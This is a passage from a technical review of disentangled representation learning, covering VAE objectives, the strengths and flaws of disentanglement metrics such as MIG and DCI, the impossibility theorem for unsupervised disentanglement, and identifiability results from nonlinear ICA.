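averaged over the data. Setting $\gamma=C=0$ gives beta-VAE, $\beta=1$ with $C=0$ gives FactorVAE, and $\gamma=0$ with a rising $C$ gives AnnealedVAE. There is no covariance term, so DIP-VAE is not a special case.

In AnnealedVAE, total correlation can grow when $C$ exceeds the information available in the images. The combination addresses this weakness by penalising total correlation, which pushes the surplus into the dimension-wise KL, where it does not make the dimensions dependent. It still scores the aligned and rotated Gaussian codes equally.

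Lang and colleagues tested bfVAE on MNIST, CelebA and five tabular data sets. Only the two synthetic tabular data sets have known factors. The smaller one has 15 columns generated from four factors, and the next table shows averages over ten runs on it.

| Method | Weight on the KL term | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.05, with $C=15$ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
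| FactorVAE | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.13 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 2.18 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.70 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 2.36 |

bfVAE's higher FactorVAE score is evidence for the combined penalty, since the standard deviations over runs were 0.03 for bfVAE and 0.06 for FactorVAE. The advantage in reconstruction is harder to attribute to the combination, because the two methods with low error also had a very small weight on the KL term, while the others had that weight fixed at 1. On the larger synthetic table, with 100 columns and six factors, bfVAE, FactorVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE all scored 1.00 on both measures.

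For data without known factors, Lang and colleagues devised an index that is high when different latent dimensions affect different columns or pixels. On this index, bfVAE scored 0.184 on MNIST and 0.116 on CelebA, about twice the next best method's score on each. But separate factors often change the same pixels, as horizontal and vertical position do in dSprites, so even a perfectly disentangled code for those images could score poorly. Lang and colleagues did not test bfVAE on dSprites or any other image set with known factors. They also chose new values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $C$ for each data set.

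## How disentanglement is scored

Four of the papers that introduced the six objectives also each introduced a disentanglement score: the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, the mutual information gap (MIG) and SAP. Other groups added Modularity, DCI and the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS). These scores measure different things, so a code can do very well on one and badly on another.

### What the scores need and what they measure

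All of these scores require the true factors. The BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and IRS also need images in which one factor keeps a chosen value while the others vary. These images can come from a rendering program or from a dataset like dSprites that contains every combination of factor values. MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI need only a random sample of images with their factor values.

Locatello and colleagues computed most of their scores from about 10,000 labelled images, which is a lot for methods meant to work without labels. Repeating the calculation gave similar results with 10,000 images but much less stable ones with 100. Lang and colleagues devised an index that needs no factor values, but it does not test whether dimensions match factors.

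The scores measure two main properties. The first, called disentanglement or modularity, is that each dimension of the code depends on at most one factor. The second, called completeness or compactness, is that each factor affects only one dimension. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) illustrates the difference with rectangles of length $x$ and width $y$. The code $(x, x^2, y, y^3)$ is disentangled but not complete, because every dimension depends on one factor but each factor affects two dimensions. A code with a single dimension that depends on both length and width is complete but not disentangled.

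Some scores also measure informativeness, which is how accurately a predictor can recover the factors from the whole code. A rotated code can be perfectly informative without having either of the other two properties.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

The BetaVAE score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor was held fixed within pairs of images. For each example, one factor is chosen at random and 64 pairs are drawn. The two images in a pair share that factor's value but otherwise vary. The images are encoded, and the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair is averaged over the 64 pairs to give one vector, labelled with the fixed factor. Locatello and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 such vectors and measured its accuracy on 5,000 new ones.

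In a disentangled code, the dimension for the fixed factor has an average difference of zero. But the classifier can also reach 100% when the code separates only $K-1$ of $K$ factors. Suppose each of those factors has its own dimension, scaled so that the average difference $e_k$ is about 1 when factor $k$ varies and 0 when it is fixed. A linear classifier can assign the value $-e_k$ to each of these factors and a constant $-0.5$ to the missing one, then choose the factor with the highest value. When factor $k$ is fixed, its value of 0 is the highest. When the missing factor is fixed, the others have values of about $-1$, so the classifier correctly chooses the missing factor. The beta-VAE described earlier scored 100% in this way while ignoring orientation.

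The classifier can also combine dimensions, so it does not require one factor per dimension. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) built codes for eight factors in which every dimension mixed two factors equally. These codes still got a perfect BetaVAE score because each factor affected a distinct pair of dimensions.

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to avoid both problems. Each batch contains images that share the value of one factor. The variance of each dimension within the batch is divided by its variance over the whole data set, and the dimension with the lowest ratio receives a vote for the fixed factor. After many batches, each dimension is assigned to the factor for which it received the most votes, and the score is the accuracy of this rule on new batches. If the code does not encode one of $K$ factors, the votes from batches that fix that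 factor go at random to dimensions that encode the other factors. The rule then misclassifies all those batches, and the score is $(K-1)/K$, or 75% with four factors.

The FactorVAE score depends on which dimension varies least when a factor is fixed, even if it varies only slightly less than the others. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built a code in which all three dimensions were similar weighted sums of three factors. The weights in the first dimension were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Fixing the first factor reduces that dimension's variance to 62% of its usual value and the variance of the other two to about 76%. That difference was enough for a score of 1, although every dimension mixed all three factors.

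The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores can differ widely for a rotated code. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), such a code scored 0.96 on BetaVAE and 0.34 on FactorVAE, while a random code scored 0.34 and 0.33. Neither score has a floor of zero, because guessing among $K$ factors is right $1/K$ of the time.

The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) fixes the factor that a dimension is supposed to represent, changes the other factors, and records the largest shift in that dimension. A score near 1 means that the other factors barely affect that dimension.

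### Scores built on a table of factors and dimensions

MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI all begin with a table of how strongly each factor is related to each dimension. A formula then reduces the table to one number. Locatello and colleagues treat these as separate steps, since any of the formulas can be applied to any of the tables.

For MIG, the table contains mutual informations. If $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the factors, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the dimensions with the most and second most information about $v_k$, then

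$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k)-I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$ puts factors with few and many values on the same scale. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest mutual information because a rotated code can have two dimensions equally informative about a factor. They computed MIG from sampled codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used mean codes and sorted each dimension into 20 bins, so their scores are not directly comparable. The entropy of a continuous factor can be zero or negative, and *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) warns that dividing by it can be numerically unstable.

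SAP uses the same kind of gap but measures how well each dimension predicts a factor on its own. For continuous factors, Kumar and colleagues used $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that a straight line explains. For categorical factors, they used the accuracy of a classifier that places thresholds on the dimension. Because $R^2$ captures only linear relationships, SAP can be low even when a code is perfectly disentangled. Sepliarskaia and colleagues measured a SAP of only 0.32 for such a code, in which each dimension was the 15th power of its factor.

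Modularity uses the mutual information table but looks at one dimension at a time. If $\theta_j$ is the most information that dimension $j$ has about any factor, its score is

$$1-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne k^*}\frac{I(z_j;v_k)^2}{\theta_j^2},$$

where $k^*$ is the factor that gives this maximum. The final score is the plain average over dimensions. Mixing can cost surprisingly little: with five factors, a dimension that is equally informative about two of them still scores 0.75. Unused dimensions count as much as useful ones, and because the formula divides by the maximum, it can give a high value to a dimension that contains almost no information.

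DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and reports the three separately. A predictor is trained to recover each factor from the code, and $R_{jk}$ is the importance of dimension $j$ in predicting factor $k$. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formulas. For disentanglement, first turn each dimension's importances into shares, then measure how concentrated they are:

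$$P_{jk}=\frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{k'}R_{jk'}},\qquad D_j=1+\sum_{k=1}^K P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}.$$

$D_j$ is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. DCI Disentanglement is the average of $D_j$, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so unused dimensions have little effect. DCI Completeness applies the same idea to each factor. With $d$ dimensions,

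$$\tilde P_{jk}=\frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}R_{j'k}},\qquad C_k=1+\sum_{j=1}^d\tilde P_{jk}\log_d\tilde P_{jk},$$

and the score is the average of $C_k$ over factors. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictor itself.

### One table, two verdicts

Suppose a data set has two factors, colour and size, with four equally common values each. A three-dimensional code splits colour between its first two dimensions and encodes size in the third. The table gives the mutual information between each dimension and each factor, as a fraction of the factor's entropy.

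| Factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The gap is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for colour and 0.9 for size, so MIG, their average, is 0.5. Using the same numbers as importances, DCI Disentanglement is 1 because no dimension relates to more than one factor. For DCI Completeness, the shares for colour are 5/9 and 4/9, which gives $C=0.37$. Size has $C=1$, so the average is 0.69.

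The scores reverse when a code puts both factors into $z_1$. Suppose $z_1$ has 16 levels, one for each combination of colour and size, and holds 0.9 of the information about each factor, while the other two dimensions hold nothing. Both gaps are 0.9, so MIG is 0.9. DCI Completeness is 1, but DCI Disentanglement is 0 because $z_1$ matters equally for both factors.

MIG and SAP therefore measure completeness, although their authors presented them as disentanglement scores. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that a dimension can capture several factors even when SAP is high, but they expected this mostly when the factors were correlated.

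### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues compared how the scores ranked the models in their study. On dSprites and two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with backgrounds taken from a painting, all the scores except Modularity and, to some extent, IRS were strongly correlated. On the other data sets the correlations were mild. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well with each other, as did MIG and DCI Disentanglement.

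The close match between MIG and DCI Disentanglement is odd, since they measure different properties. Part of the explanation is that, as Locatello and colleagues found, their models seldom spread one factor over several dimensions that encoded nothing else. More often, factors and dimensions matched one to one, so both properties held, or several factors were mixed across several dimensions, so both failed.

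The tables also affect the result. When Locatello and colleagues applied all the formulas to the same table, MIG agreed most closely with SAP and DCI Completeness, as the definitions suggest, and less with DCI Disentanglement. With their usual tables, MIG and SAP agree less because SAP's table comes from a linear classifier, which found many weak relations that the other methods did not. Locatello and colleagues suspect that these relations were spurious.

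Even the two more reliable tables can give different results for which factors are entangled in the same model. For the model with the highest DCI Disentanglement on 3D Shapes, the importances from boosted decision trees suggested that object colour and size were the most entangled factors, while mutual information suggested viewing angle and wall colour. Changing the table also changed how a formula ranked the models, more so for DCI Disentanglement and Modularity than for MIG and SAP.

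Two models trained on 3D Shapes show how much the choice of score can matter:

| Model | MIG | DCI Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The two models' latent traversals look about equally disentangled, and Locatello and colleagues thought the DIP-VAE-I model might even be the better one, but its MIG score is half the other model's. This is probably because DIP-VAE-I can split a factor across spare dimensions, which lowers MIG but not DCI Disentanglement.

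### Tests on codes with known structure

The correct score for a trained model is unknown, so Carbonneau and colleagues specified the relation between factors and codes. In one test, they encoded each of four angles by its cosine and sine. In two others, they copied each factor into two or four dimensions. The DCI scores in the table use a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as the predictor.

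| Code | MIG | DCI Disentanglement | DCI Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine of each angle | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Two copies of each factor | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Four copies of each factor | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

MIG gives all three codes a score of zero because it compares only the two dimensions most informative about a factor. DCI Completeness distinguishes two copies of a factor from four. Whether these codes deserve a low score depends on their use. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that disentanglement usually matters more than completeness, because many useful factors, such as an angle or a speaker's voice, need several dimensions.

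Their other tests exposed weaknesses in both families. Noise in the code lowered the scores based on mutual information even when each factor still had its own dimension. Curved relations between factors and codes also lowered them, because they spread the codes unevenly across the bins. DCI Disentanglement scored above 0.3 on pure noise when the predictor was a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. The random forest did not have this problem, but it was the slowest method and needed careful tuning to avoid overfitting.

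The DCI formula also has problems. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider 11 factors and 11 dimensions, where each dimension has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the others. Most people would call this code well disentangled, but it scores only 0.6 because the entropy gives many small importances a heavy weight. In their second example, one dimension captures a single factor and carries almost all the importance, while another is nearly useless. This code scores 0.96 even though it barely represents the second factor. Of the five scores they examined, they judged that only MIG correctly measures its intended property, which is completeness.

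In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) ran a wider set of tests with constructed codes. DCI Disentanglement stayed perfect when the code lost nine of ten factors, because a missing factor does not make the remaining dimensions less pure. Correlation between the true factors lowered the score even for codes that represented each factor separately. When the code had more dimensions than there were factors, the score could be too low for disentangled codes and too high for entangled ones. They conclude that no single score is reliable in every setting.

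The choice of predictor can affect the score as much as the code does. Eastwood and colleagues measured DCI Disentanglement on MPI3D photographs of a robot arm, using either a neural network or a random forest as the predictor, each with its own measure of importance.

| Representation | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| True factors with slight noise | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.17 |
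| Ordinary VAE | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 |

With the random forest, raw pixels appear twice as disentangled as the beta-VAE's code. This is probably because the forest has thousands of pixels to choose from and can use different ones for different factors, so few pixels matter for more than one factor. The two predictors agree much better on the small codes, where the score is more trustworthy.

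### Current recommendations

Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, preferably computed from both the boosted-tree importances and the mutual information table. Carbonneau and colleagues also prefer DCI, computed with a random forest whose settings have been checked by cross-validation. They advise reporting disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately, giving results for each factor, and repeating the measurement to show its spread. Informativeness is essential because, as the lost-factor test shows, a code can score high on disentanglement without representing all the factors.

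Reporting all three DCI scores also has a theoretical justification. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the code reproduces the standardised factors exactly, apart from their order and signs, if all three scores are perfect, the predictor is linear, and the code has as many dimensions as there are factors. With a suitable nonlinear predictor, the code may also rescale each factor separately, possibly nonlinearly. Eastwood and colleagues also measure size, the number of factors divided by the number of code dimensions, and explicitness, which is high when a simple predictor can recover the factors. The linearly mixed factors in the table above have perfect explicitness despite their low disentanglement.

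*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) proposes two scores, minimality and sufficiency, for factors that depend on one another. Minimality is highest when a dimension contains no information about the image beyond what its factor provides. Sufficiency is highest when the dimension contains all the information the image provides about its factor. Neither score requires a dimension to be unrelated to the other factors, which would be impossible if the factors were related.

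Researchers still mostly use the scores from 2018, often several at once. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports DCI Disentanglement with boosted trees, the FactorVAE score and MIG. *GDLAM* (2026) evaluates a model of robot actions with Modularity, MIG and DCI, using six directions of arm movement and the gripper as the seven factors.

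## The impossibility theorem and what it rules out

Every score in the previous section needs the true factors, but the six objectives use only images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone, however many there are, cannot determine the factors. A method can find the right factors only if it has an inductive bias and the data suit that bias.

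### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are at least two factors, $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$, and their density factorises as $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, which makes them independent. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$, each mapping the set of possible factor values onto itself, for which

$$P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for every } u,\qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\ \text{ for all } i,j \text{ and almost every } u.$$

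The first condition means that the new factors $\hat z=f(z)$ have the same distribution as the old ones, so they are independent too. The second means that a small change in any old factor changes every new one.

The proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $g_j(z_j)$, the probability of a value no larger than $z_j$. Each percentile has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
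2. Replace each percentile by the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, $t_j=\Phi^{-1}(g_j(z_j))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Multiply the vector $t$ by an orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so the result is still standard normal, but each of its coordinates now depends on every $t_j$.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1 in each coordinate, which restores the original distribution of every factor.

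The full map is $f=g^{-1}\circ\Phi\circ A\circ\Phi^{-1}\circ g$. All the mixing comes from $A$, since the other steps treat each coordinate separately. To construct $A$, Locatello and colleagues pick a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 and form a vector $v$ whose first entry is $\sqrt\alpha$ and whose other entries are all $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. The matrix $A=I-2vv^\top$ is a reflection with no zero entries. With three factors and $\alpha=1/3$, it has 1/3 along the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else. Each $\alpha$ gives a different $f$, so there are infinitely many such maps.

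If the factors are already standard normal, the other steps cancel and $f$ is just $A$. This is similar to the rotated Gaussian code, which all six objectives failed to distinguish from the aligned one.

### Two uniform factors

The result does not depend on the Gaussian's rotational symmetry, although the Gaussian case uses it. Uniform factors lack this symmetry. Take images of a dot whose horizontal position $z_1$ and vertical position $z_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Simply rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees turns the square of possible positions into a diamond. The new coordinates are dependent, because one can reach its extreme only when the other is at its midpoint.

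The theorem's function avoids this by rotating on the normal scale:

$$\hat z_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t_1+t_2}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \hat z_2=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t_1-t_2}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad t_j=\Phi^{-1}(z_j).$$

| Position of the dot $(z_1,z_2)$ | Alternative factors $(\hat z_1,\hat z_2)$ |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.97, 0.50) |

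Moving the dot right from the centre raises both alternative factors. Moving it up raises one and lowers the other. Yet the alternative factors are also independent and uniform. To check this, write $s=At$ for the rotated vector and $\varphi$ for the normal density. The function stretches areas by

$$\frac{\varphi(s_1)\,\varphi(s_2)}{\varphi(t_1)\,\varphi(t_2)}=e^{(\|t\|^2-\|s\|^2)/2}=1,$$

because rotation does not change the length of a vector. A function that maps the square onto itself and preserves area leaves a uniform distribution uniform, so total correlation is zero for both pairs of factors.

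The theorem requires factors with a density, which the dSprites factors lack because they take only finitely many values. But dSprites contains every combination exactly once, so any one-to-one relabelling of the combinations preserves their distribution. For example, if $a$ and $b$ number the horizontal and vertical positions from 0 to 31, the remainders of $a+b$ and $a+2b$ after division by 32 are also independent and uniform, and moving the shape one step horizontally or vertically changes both remainders.

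### From the theorem to the conclusion

The theorem concerns distributions of factors and does not mention learning. Locatello and colleagues reach their conclusion about learning through the following argument:

1. One generator draws independent factors $z$ and makes an image from them using $p(x|z)$.
2. By the theorem, $\hat z=f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.
3. A second generator can therefore draw $\hat z$ from that distribution, compute $z=f^{-1}(\hat z)$ and make the image as before. Both generators produce the same distribution of images.
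4. An unsupervised method receives only images, so nothing in its training data depends on which generator made them.
5. Suppose its code is perfectly disentangled for the first generator. Changing one coordinate of $\hat z$ changes every coordinate of $z$, and therefore every dimension of the code that represents a factor. The code is entangled for the second generator.

Therefore, no method can give a disentangled code for both generators. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that more data would not help. Many supervised methods approach the right answer as the data grow, but here even complete knowledge of the image distribution leaves both generators possible.

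The argument is sound, but its conclusion is about all possible generators. The second generator in the dot example would have to draw two numbers, convert them to the normal scale, rotate them and convert them back before placing the dot. Most people would find that a strange account of how the images arose. The images provide no evidence against it, but a preference for simpler decoders would rule it out. That preference is an inductive bias of the method, and it helps only if the real generator is the simple one. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases on both the models and the data.

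### What was already known from nonlinear ICA

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) had faced this problem for decades. ICA tries to recover independent sources from observed mixtures, such as individual speakers' voices from several microphone recordings. A model is identifiable if any two versions that produce the same distribution of observations also have the same sources, apart from harmless differences such as order or scale.

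When the mixing is linear, independent sources are identifiable as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. For example, the joint distribution of two independent uniform sources fills a square. Rotating the square into a diamond makes the coordinates dependent, so we can find the right rotation by looking for independent coordinates.

Nonlinear mixing removes this guarantee. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen writes that his 1999 article with Pajunen showed that the solution to nonlinear ICA is highly non-unique when the data have no temporal structure. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) credit that article with two general ways to construct false solutions.

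The first is the Darmois construction. With two microphones, let $y_1$ be the percentile of the first recording, and let $y_2$ be the percentile of the second among all cases with the same first recording. Then $y_1$ and $y_2$ are uniform and independent. But $y_1$ is only the first recording on a different scale, with both voices still mixed. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) call it absurd that any observed variable could count as a source in this way.

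The second construction applies a function that mixes the sources without changing their distribution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that follows the same four steps as Locatello and colleagues' proof. Khemakhem and colleagues describe those steps as a well-known proof.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier ICA results and call their own theorem perhaps unsurprising. The main novelty they claim is an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. They use a matrix with no zero entries, because a general rotation might leave some factors unmixed. The theorem also drew attention to the problem in a field whose methods, as Khemakhem and colleagues point out, had no proof of identifiability.

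Locatello and colleagues proved the result only for independent factors but expected it to extend to dependent ones, and Khemakhem and colleagues give the extension. For any random vector $z$, a theorem of Hyvärinen and Pajunen gives a function $g$ that turns $z$ into independent standard normal variables. If $M$ is an orthogonal matrix, the function $g^{-1}(Mg(z))$ then preserves the distribution of $z$ whether or not the factors are independent.

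### Adding an observed variable

Under the theorem, disentanglement may still be possible in three cases: the method is given more than the images, the data has a special structure, or the decoder comes from a restricted class. Assumptions about the distribution of the factors are not enough by themselves, because the theorem holds even if the method is given that exact distribution.

Khemakhem and colleagues add an observed variable $u$, such as a class label or a time index, and assume that the factors are independent for each value of $u$. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior $p(z)$ with a learned prior $p(z|u)$, so a false solution must preserve the distribution of the factors for every value of $u$ at once.

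Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in one segment of a recording, but in another segment the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees is undetectable in the first segment. In the second, it gives the new coordinates a correlation of $(4-1)/(4+1)=0.6$, which violates the assumption of independence.

If $u$ affects $k$ parameters of each factor's distribution and there are $n$ factors, the full theorem requires at least $nk+1$ values of $u$ at which the parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. With five factors whose means and variances both change, that is 11 values. The decoder can be almost any function that gives different outputs for different factor values. Under some further smoothness conditions, iVAE then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. This result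 does not hold when the factors are Gaussian and $u$ changes only their means, because rotating the means along with the factors gives an equally good model.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on synthetic data with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. They matched each recovered dimension to a source and averaged the correlations. The average was above 0.95 for iVAE, while an ordinary VAE, beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. Only iVAE used the segment labels, so the experiment shows the value of the extra information rather than a better use of the same data.

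The published article also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, such as black-and-white pixels. The authors later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible in such cases.

*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) relaxes the requirements on the extra variable. The variable need not make the factors independent, and it can have far fewer dimensions than there are factors, but the factors are then disentangled only "to a large extent".

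### Images that change at an even rate

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) uses no labels and instead assumes local isometry, which means that a small step in the factors, from any starting point and in any direction, changes the image by the length of the step. Equivalently, $J^\top J=I$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the factors.

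Images of the moving dot cannot have this property with respect to both its position and the alternative factors. Suppose the dot moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5) and then to (0.9, 0.9). The two steps are equally long in position, but in the alternative factors the first has length 0.45 and the second 0.35.

Horan and colleagues combine two older algorithms, Hessian Eigenmaps and linear ICA. Hessian Eigenmaps fits a flat coordinate system to each image and its nearest neighbours, then joins these into one global system. Under local isometry, this recovers the factors up to a linear mixing. Linear ICA then undoes the mixing, provided the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian. The original factors need not satisfy local isometry, as long as rescaling each one separately can produce it and the rescaled factors are non-Gaussian. They prove that the combination finds the factors as the number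 of images grows without limit.

They also tested it on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images generated with StyleGAN2. The images in each set varied in two known factors, such as the pose of a cat and the colour of its fur. The combined method found a disentangled code for all eight sets, whereas the autoencoders they tried, including a beta-VAE, did no better than PCA. On one set of cats, the average correlation with the true factors was 0.97 for the combined method and 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. They did not tune the autoencoders exhaustively, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a carefully trained VAE would do.

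These conditions were favourable because the factors were independent and uniform by design, and 3,000 images cover two factors very densely. Horan and colleagues warn that noise can mislead this kind of algorithm when the images are sparser, and that it is difficult to run on millions of images. They see no contradiction with the impossibility theorem, since they add assumptions that it does not make.

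### Restricting the decoder

Gresele and colleagues make a weaker assumption. Each factor may change the image at its own rate, but different factors must change it in perpendicular directions. The columns of $J$, one per factor, are then orthogonal. They measure departures from this condition with

$$\sum_i\log\|J_i\|-\tfrac12\log\det(J^\top J),$$

where $J_i$ is the column for factor $i$. The quantity is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. Reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately does not affect it.

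If we again assume local isometry in the dot's position, the value is zero when the factors are horizontal and vertical movement. With the alternative factors, the two directions of movement at position (0.9, 0.5) meet at about 132 degrees instead of 90, and the value is 0.30 nats.

Gresele and colleagues prove that this measure detects both kinds of false solution under certain conditions. It is positive for every Darmois solution if the observed variables are dependent, and for the rotated solution if the true decoder preserves all angles and the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian source with others. In experiments with five and seven sources, where the true decoders satisfied the assumption exactly, most models fitted the data well with or without a penalty on this measure, but those with the penalty recovered the sources better. This is expected from the impossibility theorem, since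 a good fit alone cannot identify the sources.

Excluding two known kinds of false solution does not exclude all of them. Buchholz and colleagues therefore asked which classes of decoder make independent factors identifiable:

| Decoder class | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Linear | Yes, with at most one Gaussian factor |
| Angle-preserving (conformal) | Yes, with at most one Gaussian factor and mild further conditions |
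| Orthogonal columns | Locally, which is a weaker property |
| Volume-preserving | No, not even locally |
| Any smooth invertible function | No, not even locally |

The dot example shows why requiring the decoder to preserve volume is not enough to recover the right factors. The function $f$ preserves area, so composing a volume-preserving decoder with the inverse of $f$ gives another volume-preserving decoder with the wrong factors.

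*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims that identifiability follows from orthogonal decoder columns, independent factors and at most one Gaussian factor. It describes this as a direct challenge to the impossibility result, but the theorem allows arbitrary decoders, so a result for a restricted class cannot refute it.

Those three conditions are not sufficient on their own. Suppose a decoder converts two uniform factors to the normal scale and outputs the two numbers. Its columns are orthogonal and neither factor is Gaussian. A second decoder does the same and then rotates the output by 45 degrees, which keeps the columns orthogonal. Both decoders produce the same standard normal data, but each decoder's factors are mixtures of the other's, as in the dot example. Buchholz and colleagues explicitly exclude this case when they extend their result for conformal decoders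 to allow separate rescaling of each factor.

### Other assumptions, and a test on photographs

Other results combine different assumptions about the factors and the decoder. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the latent variables form a mixture of Gaussian clusters and restricts the decoder. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) relies on properties of the generator, such as sparse effects of the factors on the image, and its results hold for a wide range of factor distributions. *DSReg* (2026) starts from Gaussian latent variables, whose distribution does not change under rotation, and recovers them from differences in their patterns of dependence.

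Proofs of this kind need careful checking. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) constructs a counterexample to show how one published identifiability result could fail.

Nobody knows the true generator of photographs, so researchers cannot verify the assumptions directly. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, tested whether repeated training finds the same features. They trained invertible networks on CelebA with a penalty that favours orthogonal columns. Up to 150 features recurred across random seeds, compared with at most 16 for tuned beta-VAEs and none for invertible networks trained without the penalty. Orthogonality therefore seems to remove much of the freedom to rotate the code. However, a feature can recur in every run without being one of the factors that produced the photographs.

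## How the controlled comparison was set up

The impossibility theorem covers every possible generator, so finding out how well the six objectives do on a particular set of images takes an experiment. Locatello and colleagues trained all six with the same network, data and optimiser, and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds. Their 2019 study used seven data sets, and the 2020 extension added an eighth.

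### Why the original results were hard to compare

FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and DIP-VAE all had their first tests on dSprites, but the experiments had little else in common.

| | FactorVAE | Beta-TCVAE | DIP-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on dSprites | Convolutional | Fully connected | Same design as for beta-VAE |
| Batch size on dSprites | 64 | 2,048 | 400 |
| Random seeds per setting | 10 | 40 in the plots of total correlation | One figure per setting |
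| Data sets with scores | dSprites, 3D Shapes | dSprites, 3D faces | dSprites, CelebA |
| Main scores | FactorVAE score | MIG | BetaVAE score, SAP |

Chen and colleagues treated shape as noise on dSprites and scored only the other four factors, whereas Locatello and colleagues also scored shape. Burgess and colleagues reported no disentanglement score for AnnealedVAE, and the published beta-VAE scores left out the lower half of the results. Kim and Mnih did not compare FactorVAE with DIP-VAE because they found no public code and too little experimental detail to reproduce DIP-VAE.

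The number of seeds limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. If scores vary across seeds as much as Jeong and Song's did for beta-VAE, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 3.4 points with ten seeds per setting and 1.5 with 50.

### The grid of runs

For each objective, Locatello and colleagues varied one hyperparameter, the regularisation strength, across six values. The last column of the table shows values from the original experiments on dSprites, or on coloured dSprites for AnnealedVAE.

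| Objective | Strength | Values in the comparison | Original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | $\beta$ | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 | 4 |
| AnnealedVAE | Final capacity $C$, in nats | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 25 |
| FactorVAE | $\gamma$ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 | 40 (best average score) |
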